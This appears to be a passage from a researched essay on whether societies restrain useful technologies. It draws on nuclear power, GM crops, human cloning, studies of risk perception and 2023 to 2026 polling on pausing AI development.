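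The costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out are easier to estimate. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023, after a short delay because of the war in Ukraine. Japan's government attributes one death to radiation from Fukushima. A study of the first half of the German closures by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, cited by Heninger, found that replacing those reactors, partly with coal, added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and killed about 1,100 people a year through air pollution. It valued the benefits, in avoided waste and accident risk, at about $0.2 billion a year.

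Governments are now lifting or reconsidering many of these restrictions. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's lower house passed a law in June 2026 to allow reactors again (Couture and van de Wiel, *The Nuclear Renaissance*, 2026). Denmark is studying whether to end a 40-year ban. Mondaq's *Rethinking Nuclear* attributes the change mainly to worries about energy security after the loss of Russian gas in 2022 and the Hormuz crisis of 2026, and to demand for power from AI data centres.

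Americans have also become more supportive of nuclear power. In 2025, 59 percent favoured building more nuclear plants, up 16 points from 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. But 53 percent would still oppose one in their own area, down from 63 percent in 2001, according to Gallup (2026).

Some nuclear plants closed for reasons that had little to do with safety. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's most famous nuclear accident, restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it 15 years before its licence expired, Physics Today reports. It is now one of three closed American plants that companies are trying to revive with federal loans, and all three shut largely because their electricity was too expensive, according to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Microsoft, which needs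 the electricity, has agreed to buy the Three Mile Island reactor's power for 20 years.

Lifting a restriction does not bring an industry back quickly. Belgium retired about two gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the same year that it repealed its phase-out. Construction began on ten reactors worldwide in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). AllAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026) reports that the capacity under construction in July 2026 was the highest in more than 35 years. Much of it is in China, however, and only 36 of the reactors were elsewhere, compared with a peak of 234 in 1977, according to Hangül (2026), in *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 17.5 percent in 1996 to 8.8 percent in 2025.

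### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States made opposite decisions about the same genetically modified (GM) crops at the same time. Critics feared that the crops would cause allergies, pass their genes to wild plants, produce weeds that no weedkiller could kill, and leave a few companies in control of the world's seed. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaign in Europe, with support from organic farmers and consumer groups.

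No GM accident set off the European restrictions. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived in late 1996, a few months after the British government, which had spent years telling the public that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it left Europeans with little reason to believe officials who said a new food was safe.

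Shops acted before most governments did. By the end of 1999, most large British supermarkets had taken GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. That June, five EU governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM plant between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. By then the EU had replaced the informal freeze with a law that requires a safety review for each crop and a label on food with more than 0.9 percent GM content in any ingredient. Since 2015, member countries have also been able to ban the growing of crops the EU has approved, and seventeen soon did.

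American regulators decided in the 1980s to judge new crops by their properties rather than by how breeders made them, so GM varieties needed no new law. Farmers adopted them quickly, and they now cover more than 90 percent of American maize, soya and cotton land. The total American GM area is over 70 million hectares. The EU's GM area peaked at about 150,000 hectares in 2013 and has since shrunk. The only GM crop grown there is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

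Europe's caution about GM crops deprived its farmers of a useful technology. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries, some of which were also harmed by Europe's caution. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

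But the EU still imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mostly GM, to feed livestock. Meat and milk from these animals don't need a GM label. European governments restricted the uses of GM crops that voters could see, in fields and on labels, but not the feed imports, where restrictions would have raised the price of meat.

The European Union's restrictions on GM crops have lasted more than 25 years and have only recently begun to loosen. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member countries agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Older GM crops remain subject to the existing rules.

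### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Restrictions on human cloning came almost as fast as the lockdowns of 2020. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone a human being. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty protocol against human cloning in January 1998. When an English court ruled in November 2001 that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament passed a law against cloning a human being in under three weeks.

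Nobody had cloned a person, so all of this was precaution. People feared deformed babies, with some reason, since the Scottish team had used 277 eggs to get one lamb. They also disliked making a child as a copy of someone else. Churches, scientists and politicians of most parties agreed, and hardly anyone opposed them. Few people wanted a cloned baby, and no company was selling them.

People disagreed about cloning when it did promise a benefit. Some researchers wanted to clone embryos for their stem cells without starting a pregnancy. The US Congress never passed a national ban, because members who opposed abortion wanted it to cover this research and other members did not. The same disagreement led the UN to adopt a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead of the treaty it had planned. Even so, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human being, although Chinese scientists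 had cloned monkeys by 2018.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. Every year since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering any trial of it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, partly because the edits were incomplete and there are easier ways to avoid HIV. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the world's rules and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly allowed it.

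This is the best support for Grace's point about coordination. Countries with very different politics adopted much the same rule without a global treaty requiring it. But they have given up little by following it so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested, and editing is still unreliable. The rule will be harder to keep when editing works well and people want to pay for it. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it can make the procedure safe.

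### Do these cases prove much?

All of these examples come from people who were looking for cases of restraint. Heninger's nuclear study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which studies cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Heninger has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that nobody there has studied. A list of technologies that spread despite early fears would be far longer and would include cars and social media.

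So the cases don't show how often restraint succeeds, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that it never does. Restraint may also be more common than the lists suggest, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. Comparisons between countries are more informative than the lists. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors and Italy gets none from its own, though reactors work the same way in both countries. Even in the year Europeans planted the most GM crops, American farmers planted nearly 500 times as much land with them.

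A stronger objection is that some of these technologies weren't worth much. Couture and van de Wiel, who are sceptical of a nuclear revival, report that about nine in ten nuclear projects go over budget, and that the average overrun is more than 100 percent. People may also have had no strong incentive to pursue these technologies, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives as the main reason to doubt its own cases. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which utilities can't sell.

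Restrictions can also cause poor economics, though. Industries usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them, and nuclear power seems to have followed that pattern until around 1970. When countries stopped building reactors, they stopped learning how to build them more cheaply. This helps to explain why nuclear power is so expensive today, but not why American orders collapsed in the 1970s. GM crops answer the objection better. Europe kept the seed out even though it was clearly worth having, since American farmers bought it year after year.

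Some of the restrictions were probably mistakes. Heninger estimates that American deaths from air pollution would fall by about 20,000 a year if reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, which was about all that coal supplied by 2022. Replacing the same amount of natural gas power would prevent about 2,000. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethics rules discouraged such trials, and the first one began after regulators had already approved several vaccines.

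People who want to stop advanced AI often agree with this criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments should ban its development. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also argue that the United States regulates too much. They think the country wrecked its own nuclear industry, and that its drug regulator kills more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. They conclude it would be absurd to hold back medicine, housing and energy but not the one technology that would kill us.

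That point is fair, but the mistakes should also worry them. Societies restricted nuclear power more than coal, although coal caused more deaths. After Chernobyl, many people demanded an end to nuclear reactors instead of better ones. A public that misjudged the risks of nuclear power and coal could also ban a harmless kind of AI and allow a dangerous one.

### How a pause might become permanent

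The AI researcher Matthew Barnett used several of these cases in 2023 to argue that a pause in AI development might never end. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could announce a short pause and keep extending it, as Germany did in 2011, when a three-month suspension became a complete phase-out. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody can build it, which is how Barnett interprets the history of American reactors.

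Two of those precedents are weaker than they look. Germany's suspension didn't become permanent through extension alone, since a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided on a gradual phase-out years earlier and Merkel had only recently reversed that decision. And if Koomey and Hultman are right, regulation was only one of several things that stopped American reactors. Some pauses have also ended. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California the following year to write safety rules, and then resumed their research.

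Barnett has a good reason to think AI would be different. The biologists could agree on precautions and resume their work, but nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. If governments demanded proof before lifting a pause, they might wait decades.

Barnett suspects that enforcing an indefinite pause would require a global police state, and opposes such a pause mainly for that reason. As computers and methods improve, training a powerful system gets cheaper, until governments would have to watch almost everyone to prevent it. Heninger disagrees, because American nuclear power stagnated for more than 40 years without a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Research also tends to cluster in a few places, so restrictions there can slow a whole field. Heninger accepts that most of this evidence covers about 50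 years at most. It therefore bears much more on whether a pause could last for a generation or two than on whether it could last for centuries, by which time dangerous systems might be very cheap to train.

### What the successful restrictions share

In most of these cases, developers needed permission to go ahead. A utility needs a licence for a reactor, and a seed company needs EU approval for a crop. Opponents could hold a technology back by delaying the permission or making it expensive, without having to get a ban passed despite the industry's lobbyists. The officials who grant permission also have reasons to be cautious. As the AI Impacts review points out, the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong, but gives them little credit when it goes well and rarely notices the good things they turn down.

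Opponents were usually organised well before the event that helped them win restrictions. Californians were fighting reactors 15 years before Three Mile Island, and Germany had a Green Party long before Fukushima. An accident seems to matter most where a campaign already exists to make use of it, although the campaign against GM succeeded without an accident involving GM.

People also had alternatives to the technologies they gave up. Italians had gas and imported electricity, European shoppers had ordinary maize, and most couples had embryo testing. Countries likewise phased out ozone-destroying chemicals once industry had replacements. Restrictions are now under most pressure in nuclear power, where wars and data centres have made the alternatives look less adequate.

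Scientists have had unusual influence over a field while it was still small. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent trillions in damage, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), but most climate scientists oppose research on it, which makes funding hard to get. Scientists can also encourage research. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

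AI lacks several of these advantages. Developers in most places need no permission to train a new model. Thousands of researchers have already built careers on the technology, and companies expect to keep much of the money it makes. A data centre that trains a dangerous system is also harder for inspectors to recognise than a half-built reactor, because it looks much like one that runs a search engine. But the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

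The biggest difference between restricting nuclear power and restricting superintelligent AI is how many countries must take part. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so Italy made itself safer by closing its own, even while France kept building. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, a national ban as effective as Italy's would protect nobody, because another country could still build one.

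## Why does a virus alarm people more than a useful technology?

Italians voted against nuclear power after an accident in another country, but kept driving even though car crashes killed thousands of them every year. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to explain why some dangers frighten people far more than others that kill at least as many. Their findings explain fairly well why a virus alarms people more than a chatbot does, but not why superintelligence, which has almost every feature that usually makes a danger frightening, causes so little alarm.

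### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to work out how much risk people accept in return for a technology's benefits. Starr used accident records rather than surveys, on the assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance by trial and error. Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

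Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, went back to the same data and found that these neat rules depended heavily on Starr's assumptions. The cube rule came partly from miners, whose wages rose with the accident rate. But miners would earn something even in a safe job. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. The curve for imposed risks had only four points, and one of them was natural disasters, to which Starr had assigned no benefit at all. Without that point, acceptable risk rose with the *sixth* power of the benefit. The curve also crossed the one for chosen risks, so no fixed ratio of 1,000 to 1 could hold. (Starr had counted driving as an imposed risk, which is debatable too.)

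Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control mattered. Most people who use a chatbot chose to, whereas nobody agrees to catch a virus. But this distinction doesn't apply to superintelligence, because someone who had never used AI would be in as much danger as everyone else.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how dangerous they thought various activities were, because accident records can't show this. They recruited 76 people through the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some people rated the risks and others the benefits. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest against it, so a 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not,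 how many times safer the activity would have to be.

Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- whether the people exposed understand the risk
- whether scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
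- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Hazards that people dreaded usually also seemed deadly and likely to kill many people at once. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few patterns behind many ratings, and found two, which they called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Unknown risk covers dangers that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm.

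In 1987 Slovic published a map of 81 hazards based on the same two factors. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both. Genetic engineering was among the most unfamiliar hazards but caused less dread. Handguns were dreaded but familiar, microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles were neither unfamiliar nor dreaded. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the original 30 items, while experts, who judged risk mostly by deaths per year, ranked it 20th.

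Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the perceived risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Nuclear power now ranked second, behind handguns. The table gives some average ratings from 2013, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded |
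|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 2.19 | 5.97 | 5.28 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 4.49 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 4.41 | 4.10 | 2.56 |
| Home appliances | 2.99 | 5.03 | 2.44 | 1.78 |
| Average of all 30 | 2.85 | 4.32 | 3.19 | 2.84 |

People rated nuclear power the least voluntary, least controllable and most dreaded of all 30 items. They also rated it the newest, although reactors had been producing electricity for nearly 60 years.

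People do not always want tighter restrictions on the things they consider riskier. In 1978, people wanted the biggest safety improvements in the things they thought most dangerous, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no clear link between the two. Their participants rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but found the current level of risk acceptable, and they wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. Some of these answers may be noise, because the study had few participants and the task was tiring and took about 90 minutes. But the same gap appeared on a larger scale in 1994, when a majority of Americans favoured nuclear power despite the dread it inspired.

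Neither study included an infectious disease or AI, but it's easy to guess roughly where they would fall. In March 2020 COVID-19 was new, scientists understood it poorly, it was killing people in large numbers, and nobody could be sure of avoiding it. An AI product that drafts emails would probably fall near the home appliances, because people choose to use it and can switch it off, and its mistakes usually harm one person at a time.

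### The affect heuristic

The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging risk and benefit by one overall feeling, so that things we like seem safer. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean a quick sense that something is good or bad, such as the feeling that comes with the word "treasure".

People who think a technology is very beneficial often also think it is less risky. In reality, risk and benefit tend to go together, because people rarely put up with things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people link high benefit with low risk more strongly when they are in a hurry. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and gave half the students only about five seconds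 for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, it was −0.71 for the hurried students and close to zero for the others. This is what we would expect if people fall back on a general feeling when they have little time to think.

In a second experiment, designed to test cause and effect, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology, covering only its risks or only its benefits, and rated all three again. The favourable text on nuclear power's benefits, for example, described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that didn't depend on imported oil, but did not mention safety.

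On average, students who read only about high benefits lowered their risk estimates for all three technologies. Information about risk also changed benefit ratings. A text that described nuclear power as safe reduced its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The text shifted the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as expected 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

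A much larger replication makes the result more credible. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) gave the same texts to 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points, and reading about high risks lowered perceived benefit by 1.01 points. But reading that the benefits were low did not raise perceived risk.

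Good news about a technology's benefits makes it seem safer, but Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feelings cause this effect. People may instead be reasoning, perhaps that a technology with large benefits would attract careful regulation.

Someone who gets useful help from an AI system every day keeps seeing evidence of its benefits, and may come to think of AI as safer without learning anything about its safety. This doesn't happen with a virus, which has no benefits to learn about. The point about AI is an extrapolation from the experiments, because reading a paragraph about natural gas is different from using a product for a year. If the replication's results hold for AI, though, calling chatbots useless won't make people more afraid of them.

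People can like a technology and still see its dangers. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items in their study. Participants gave cars some of the higher scores for both benefit and risk. People use cars every day and still know that they kill, probably because they have seen crashes or know someone who was in one.

### Memory and experience

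People also judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents make the news more often and are easier to remember. In 2020, television and newspapers reported new deaths from COVID-19 every day.

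Recent events may also have influenced the 2013 ratings. People had become much more likely than in 1978 to see aviation, handguns and skiing as risks that kill many people at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that this was because of an airliner crash in San Francisco a month before their study, a mass shooting in Florida and some well-publicised avalanches. Nuclear power had come to seem slightly less catastrophic. The fading memory of Chernobyl, which they suggest as the reason, doesn't explain this, because Americans already feared nuclear accidents at the time of the original study, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when there had been hardly any to remember. The new study also came only two years after Fukushima.

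People also respond differently to risks they read about and risks they experience. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between $3 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4. Among students who read these odds, 36 percent chose the gamble. Others learned the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what they would have won, and 88 percent of them chose it. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them, and too little when they learn from experience. One reason is that a short run of experience often doesn't include the rare event. If something goes wrong once in 100 uses, 82 percent of people will see no problem in their first 20 uses.

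Most people have used AI as a product that is usually helpful and sometimes wrong, and have only read about the catastrophes it might cause. Their experience is evidence about that product, but it is little evidence about a much more capable system that nobody has built. COVID-19 also began as something people read about, and many dismissed it at that stage. Within weeks, hospitals were full and people knew someone who was ill.

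### Misjudging exponential growth

A growing epidemic is hard to imagine because people tend to expect growth to continue in a straight line. Suppose there are 100 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. After 30 days it will have doubled ten times, to 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400 cases, half of them from the last three days. Someone who sees the number rise from 100 to 200 in the first three days, and expects another 100 every three days, will predict only 1,100.

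The same arithmetic shows why acting early matters so much. If people reduce their contacts enough for cases to double every six days instead of every three, cases will double only five times in 30 days, reaching 3,200. In March 2020 the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans underestimated the growth of the epidemic in this way. Correcting the mistake made people more supportive of social distancing.

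This bias should have made people less alarmed about the virus, and early in 2020 it probably did. But an epidemic that doubles every three days doubles ten times in a month, so people soon see that they underestimated it. A danger that doubles once a year takes a decade to grow as much, and people can go on underestimating it for most of that time. The epidemic is not evidence of whether the dangers of AI grow exponentially.

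### Where people ranked AI beside pandemics

Surveys from 2018 and 2023 show how Americans compared AI with other dangers before most of them used AI products in everyday life. In the 2018 survey, 2,000 Americans each rated some of 15 global risks. On average, they put the chance of widespread harm from AI at 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. They also thought AI would do less damage than nearly all the other risks.

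But they weren't very worried about disease either. Less than two years before COVID-19 appeared, they put the chance of infectious disease spreading at 50 percent, the fourth-lowest figure of the 15. Cyberattacks came second, at 68 percent. People could therefore worry more about a dangerous technology than a virus if they had already seen the technology do harm but hadn't seen a virus do so recently.

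In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults what was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42 percent. Eight percent chose a pandemic, and 4 percent chose AI, which came last among the five specific threats. People could pick only one answer, so the results don't show how worried they were about the threats they didn't choose. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked about AI on its own, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that it might end the human race.

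Many people accepted much of the argument for worrying about AI but did not worry much themselves. Rethink Priorities estimated that 67 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. About 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten years. Yet 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives. Worry was more closely linked to whether people expected AI to be harmful overall than to whether they expected extinction, and 48 percent expected more good than harm.

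Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons that a new group of objectors gave in their own words, with some giving more than one.

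| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement probably encouraged the most common objection by naming two other dangers. One person wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", but could still think it is fairly bad. Many of the others who gave this reason thought climate change was more urgent.

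Few people mentioned AI's benefits, but this is only weak evidence against the affect heuristic, the idea that people dismiss the danger because they like the technology. People who feel that AI is safe because they like it would probably write only that it is safe. The answers are better evidence that timing matters. Many people thought AI shouldn't be a priority because it was not yet dangerous, without explaining why preparations could wait. One person thought the danger must be far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably.

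These results are from 2023, and AI's place in the ranking may well have changed since. Some of the objections are already out of date, such as the comment that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it".

### Why dread of superintelligence is not enough

Superintelligence should score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity. People who fear it think it could kill everyone at once and that nobody could control it. It would be new, scientists don't understand how it would behave, and nobody could opt out of the risk. If these features were enough to alarm people, superintelligence would frighten them more than COVID-19, which most patients survived.

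Nuclear power shows that a useful technology can cause this kind of dread, even before a serious accident. So neither its usefulness nor the lack of a catastrophe can fully explain why people worry so little about AI.

One likely reason is that people have to believe in a danger before they can dread it. The people in the rating studies were judging things they knew existed, such as reactors and guns, while many people doubt that superintelligence is possible or that it would be hostile. Another is that the word "AI" covers both superintelligence and a tool that helps with homework. A person who answers a question about "AI" may be thinking mostly of the homework tool. (People could also separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but the association with weapons made the power stations more frightening.)

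The theory also predicts what people say when asked about a danger better than it predicts how often they think about it. In 2023, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race, and a majority accepted the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet most people rarely worried about the danger. In 2020, people thought about the virus without being asked, because it had closed their children's schools.

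The danger of nuclear power was also easy to picture, because by the time utilities were building reactors, most people had seen photographs of Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. Most people's pictures of superintelligence come from films, which make the danger easy to imagine but also easy to dismiss.

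## Why has public support for restricting AI not become law?

In 2023 most Americans rarely worried about AI. By the autumn of 2026 most wanted it to develop more slowly, but Congress had passed no law to slow it down. In an AP-NORC poll from the weeks before the November midterm elections, 64 percent said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

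### What people say they want

Polls differ on how many Americans support pausing AI development. In early September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans. Days later, 48 percent of the 2,064 adults in a Politico poll wanted a pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

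Two more polls from that month help explain the gap. One is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), and the other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll, September 2026 | What people could answer | For restraint | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, released 9 September | Support or oppose the bill | 68% support | 25% oppose |
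| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Four options on pace | 30% stop, 47% slow down | 23% everything else |

Data for Progress described one proposal and asked whether people supported it, so people unhappy with how things were going could say so only by agreeing. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because it would bring significant benefits. Support for a proposal is usually lower when people also hear the case against it, and 22 percent of Politico's respondents said they didn't know.

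Quinnipiac offered a middle option, and 47 percent of respondents chose it, saying they wanted companies to slow down. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI and that very few want to stop it altogether.

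Sponsors matter because they decide what to ask and which results to publish. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and wants required safety standards, found in *The AI Safety Majority* that voters prefer such standards to a ban by three to one. Data for Progress tested a bill from two progressive politicians two weeks before they released it and before opponents had spent anything on attacking it. The 68 percent support it found fairly measures first reactions to the idea, but probably overestimates the support that would remain after a campaign.

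In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from around the world and found that small differences in wording produced very different answers. They also knew of no long-running, comprehensive survey of American attitudes to AI, so it's hard to tell a change in opinion from a change in the questions asked.

Despite these differences, more people wanted restraint than opposed it in every poll in the table. When Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour and 9 percent against. But the proposed restrictions would require people to give up very little. In March 2020, people who told a pollster they supported the lockdown were already living under it. If AI development were paused, people would keep the chatbots they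 already use and lose only improvements they haven't seen yet.

Opinion in Britain is much the same. Politico's pollster, Public First, put the same questions to more than two thousand people in each of six countries. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51 percent, and lowest in Germany, at 45 percent, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (2026). IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports a margin of error of 2.2 points for each figure, so Britain's lead over the United States may be due to chance. In Britain, 53 percent said they would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safer. In September 2023, 60 percent of Britons thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3 percent thought it was doing too much, according to Dreksler and colleagues. Before winning the 2024 election,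 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025.

Neil Chilson, who also criticized the Covid comparison, told Politico that most people had heard frightening stories about AI but had not yet felt its benefits. He noted that in five of the six countries at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and predicted that experience would overcome the fear. American data give some reason to doubt this. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 67 percent of people had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Even among the few who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

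Some of this support has become law. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California's and New York's mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't slow AI development down, though most people say they want it slowed.

### How much voters care

Legislators can ignore a majority without losing votes if that majority votes on other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues "very important" to their vote. The economy ranked first, at 84 percent, and AI ranked eleventh, at 44 percent, just behind abortion (46 percent) and gun policy (45 percent). AI was very important to 54 percent of those who planned to vote for Democrats and 34 percent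 of those who planned to vote for Republicans.

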